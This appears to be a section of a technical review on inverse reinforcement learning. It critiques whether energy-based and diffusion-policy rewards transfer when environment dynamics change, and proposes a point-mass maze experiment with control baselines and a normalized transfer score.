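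Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments the expert demonstrates in. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose these environments from a fixed set of dynamics. For example, suppose the only unknown is how many extra minutes a driver would travel to avoid a toll. When the toll bridge is so much faster that the driver takes it 99% of the time, each trip reveals little. The information in one choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the bridge, so a trip when the driver is equally likely to take either road gives about 25 times as much information.

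Their algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. After n rounds, the largest shortfall in true return across the set is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of how many dynamics are available. The same rate applies to dynamics outside the set, but some error may remain however much data is collected. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

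The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. If the expert is not quite optimal, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to the expert's shortfall. The proofs do not cover an energy network that learns its own features from raw joint angles.

### Results that resemble transfer

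*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* reports that EnergyFlow is more robust than ordinary diffusion and flow policies when objects start in unfamiliar places. The tests have three levels of difficulty. The two easier levels move the objects the robot has to touch by increasing amounts, and the hardest also moves the targets. EnergyFlow succeeded more often than the other policies at the two harder levels. On a real robot, it succeeded in every trial from three different starting arrangements.

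These results are useful evidence about a policy. EnergyFlow scored the actions its cloned policy generated in the altered scenes, but did not train a new learner on its energy there. Doing so would still not have tested whether the reward was free of the old dynamics, because moving the objects does not change the dynamics. Pushing a nut has the same effect wherever the nut starts. Under unchanged dynamics, the exact log-probabilities of the expert's actions, used as a reward, lead to the same policy as the true reward from every starting state, so shifted starts cannot distinguish the two. Shifted starts test whether a network gives sensible outputs for inputs unlike its training data.

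The paper's theoretical argument for robustness has the same scope. It bounds the learned score's error on unfamiliar data by its error on the training data, plus a measure of how much the two kinds of data differ, plus a term for the network's complexity. The proof assumes that the true score is the same function for both kinds of data. If the dynamics change, so do the soft Q-values and the score of an expert who adapts to the new dynamics. A network could then satisfy the bound and still lead to the wrong actions.

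Chen and colleagues describe the output of Loop-Free IRL as "stable and transferable reward signals". They base this on good results across several tasks, but they fitted a separate reward network to each task and tested it without changing the dynamics. The results are evidence that the method works on different kinds of problems, but they don't show whether any one reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

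There is still stronger theoretical reason to expect transfer from Loop-Free IRL than from a raw energy, because in the ideal case it recovers the true reward plus potential shaping. But its final network takes only the state and action as inputs, so the shaping it learns is tied to the next states of the training environment. If the dynamics change, a poorly chosen offset would no longer cancel, just as the choice of v matters in the altered two-state environment. Giving the network the next state as a third input might avoid this, if the network generalised correctly to transitions that were impossible before the change.

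Michaud and colleagues came closer to testing transfer in their experiments with an extra goal block and a hidden game score, where they trained new policies on frozen rewards. However, they changed what was in the scene or on the screen, not what each action did.

### A transfer test for an energy reward

A point-mass maze like Fu and colleagues' would be a suitable place to start because the true reward is simple, policies train quickly, and the researcher can change the dynamics without changing the goal. An expert demonstrates in a maze whose wall has an opening on the left, and the researcher fits the energy to these demonstrations and freezes it. The researcher then makes three changes separately, because they test different weaknesses.

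| Change | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| New starting positions, with the same walls and controls | The energy is unreliable in unfamiliar states |
| Rotated controls, so that a push to the left moves the point in another direction | The reward favours the expert's commands and not their results |
| An opening on the right of the wall | The reward favours the expert's route and not its destination |

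New starting positions serve as a control. If a reward fails there, its failure in the other two tests is weak evidence that the changed dynamics are to blame. With rotated controls, the learner can follow the expert's exact path, so the states stay familiar, but it needs different commands. EBIL's energy should have difficulty with this because it includes the log-probability of the expert's action. NEAR's energy doesn't include actions, so in theory it should pass, and the moved opening is a harder test for it.

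The guarantee for a single expert covers only small changes to the dynamics, so testing each change at several sizes to find where the reward starts to fail is more informative than testing one large change. The researcher can rotate the controls by 10°, 45°, 90° and 180°, and move the opening in small steps.

The true reward, the training algorithm, its temperature and the number of training steps should stay the same throughout. Every episode should have the same length, continuing after the point reaches the goal if necessary, so that a constant reward cannot encourage the learner to finish early or to delay. The researcher should use the original maze to choose the constants that convert the energy into a reward, the noise width and the stopping point for training the energy. Liu and colleagues chose the conversion constants separately for each task, but choosing them again in the altered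 maze would use information from the true reward, which the energy is supposed to replace. For NEAR, the researcher should also fix the noise width and switch off the adjustment that compares each reward with the learner's recent average.

At least six other results are necessary for comparison:

- a new policy trained on the true reward in the altered maze, which shows what is achievable
- the cloned policy from the original maze, without retraining
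- a new policy trained on the cloned policy's log-probabilities as a reward
- a new policy trained on the output of an untrained energy network
- a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward
- a new policy trained on the recovered reward in the original maze

The log-probabilities are the most important of these for testing the claim that an energy captures what the expert wants. If the energy does no better than the log-probabilities in the altered maze, there is no evidence that it contains anything more transferable than the expert's habits. The result in the original maze shows whether a reward failed to transfer or never worked in the first place. GAN-GCL's reward probably never worked.

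Returns from different tasks are easier to compare on a common scale:

score = (R − R_old) / (R_true − R_old)

Here R is the true return of the policy trained on the recovered reward, R_old is that of the old policy without retraining, and R_true is that of the policy trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means the recovered reward is as useful as the true one, and a score of 0 means retraining on it gained nothing. With GAIL's policy as the old one, AIRL's state-only reward scores 0.98 in Fu and colleagues' maze and 0.51 on the disabled ant, while its state-action reward scores −0.06 and 0.05, respectively. Each score should be averaged over several energies fitted from different random starting weights, with several policies trained on each.

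If the energy fails to transfer, a second set of demonstrations can help show why. The researcher can record the same expert in another maze with different walls and keep the altered maze for testing. If the ambiguity of the original demonstrations caused the failure, a method that looks for one reward to explain both sets should transfer better. Adding the new recordings to EBIL's training data would probably not help, because a density fitted to both sets assigns high values to both routes but does not represent the goal they share.
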